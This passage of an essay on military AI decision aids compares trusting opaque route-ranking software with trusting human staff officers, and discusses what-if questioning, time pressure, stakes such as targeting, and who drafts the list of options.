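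Commanders have always relied on staff officers whose thinking they can't inspect. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, compares the demand for explainable AI with the limits of human deliberation, and the comparison is fair. A major who recommends North may not know all of his own reasons, and he may invent some when asked. If a colonel is allowed to approve his plan, it seems inconsistent to forbid her to approve the same plan from a machine with a better record.

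Boothby replies that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, but with AI they may not find out in time, or ever, what went wrong. Before a mistake happens, the colonel can ask the major whether he has heard about the bridge and whether he left anything off the list. A good major will tell her about the bridge unprompted. The aid in this example will neither answer such questions nor volunteer the information, but in one respect it is easier to question. She can change the bridge from "standing" to "down", rerun the ranking and compare the two results exactly, whereas the major would remember being asked the first time. So the comparison with staff suggests asking the machine what a colonel would ask a major, by whatever means work on a machine, rather than approving its plans without questions.

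### Stakes, time and who drew up the list

When time is short, it is reasonable not to demand an explanation at the moment of approval, but the officer should still have the what-if answers, because someone can prepare them earlier. "North leads only if the bridge is at least 71% likely to be standing; last photograph 12:00" takes a few seconds to read, and the detailed displays in the vehicle experiments generally didn't slow people down. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, time pressure makes people worse at using advice, and transparency doesn't seem to correct this, so a hurried officer may read the line and approve North anyway.

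When someone has only seconds to approve a machine's option, as with an incoming missile, they can hardly decide on the particular case. The real decision belongs to whoever switched the system on and set its limits, and that person had time to learn how it fails. Deciding earlier requires more understanding, because that person must answer for situations they can't yet see.

When the stakes are higher, the officer needs better what-if answers and evidence that doesn't come from the aid. If the convoy carries blankets and can turn back at the river, Hall's trust in a tested aid may be enough. If it carries the only blood supply for a field hospital, she should know which facts the ranking depends on, how old the aid's information about each one is, and who could confirm them. If the options are targets, she also has to know what the scoring leaves out, such as civilians, because a strike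 can't be undone. *Algorithmic fog of war* concludes that using fully opaque AI in weapons could break the law of armed conflict. It doesn't analyse purely digital decision aids, but the same concern applies when an officer approves a target because a program ranked it first.

Whatever the stakes, the understanding Reed needs also depends on who drew up the options. If her own staff had proposed North, South, East and West and used the program only to score them, she could approve the winner knowing the threshold and the age of the data. When the program draws up the list, she also needs to know what kinds of option it discards and to have someone look through them. Her staff might find the dirt track if they sketched their own routes before opening the program's list. Asking for the best route the program rejected, and the rule that excluded it, would take less time. Either method could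 fail, since a tired staff may forget the track and the map may not show it. Without some such step, though, even an officer who understands the ranking perfectly can choose only among the roads the program kept.
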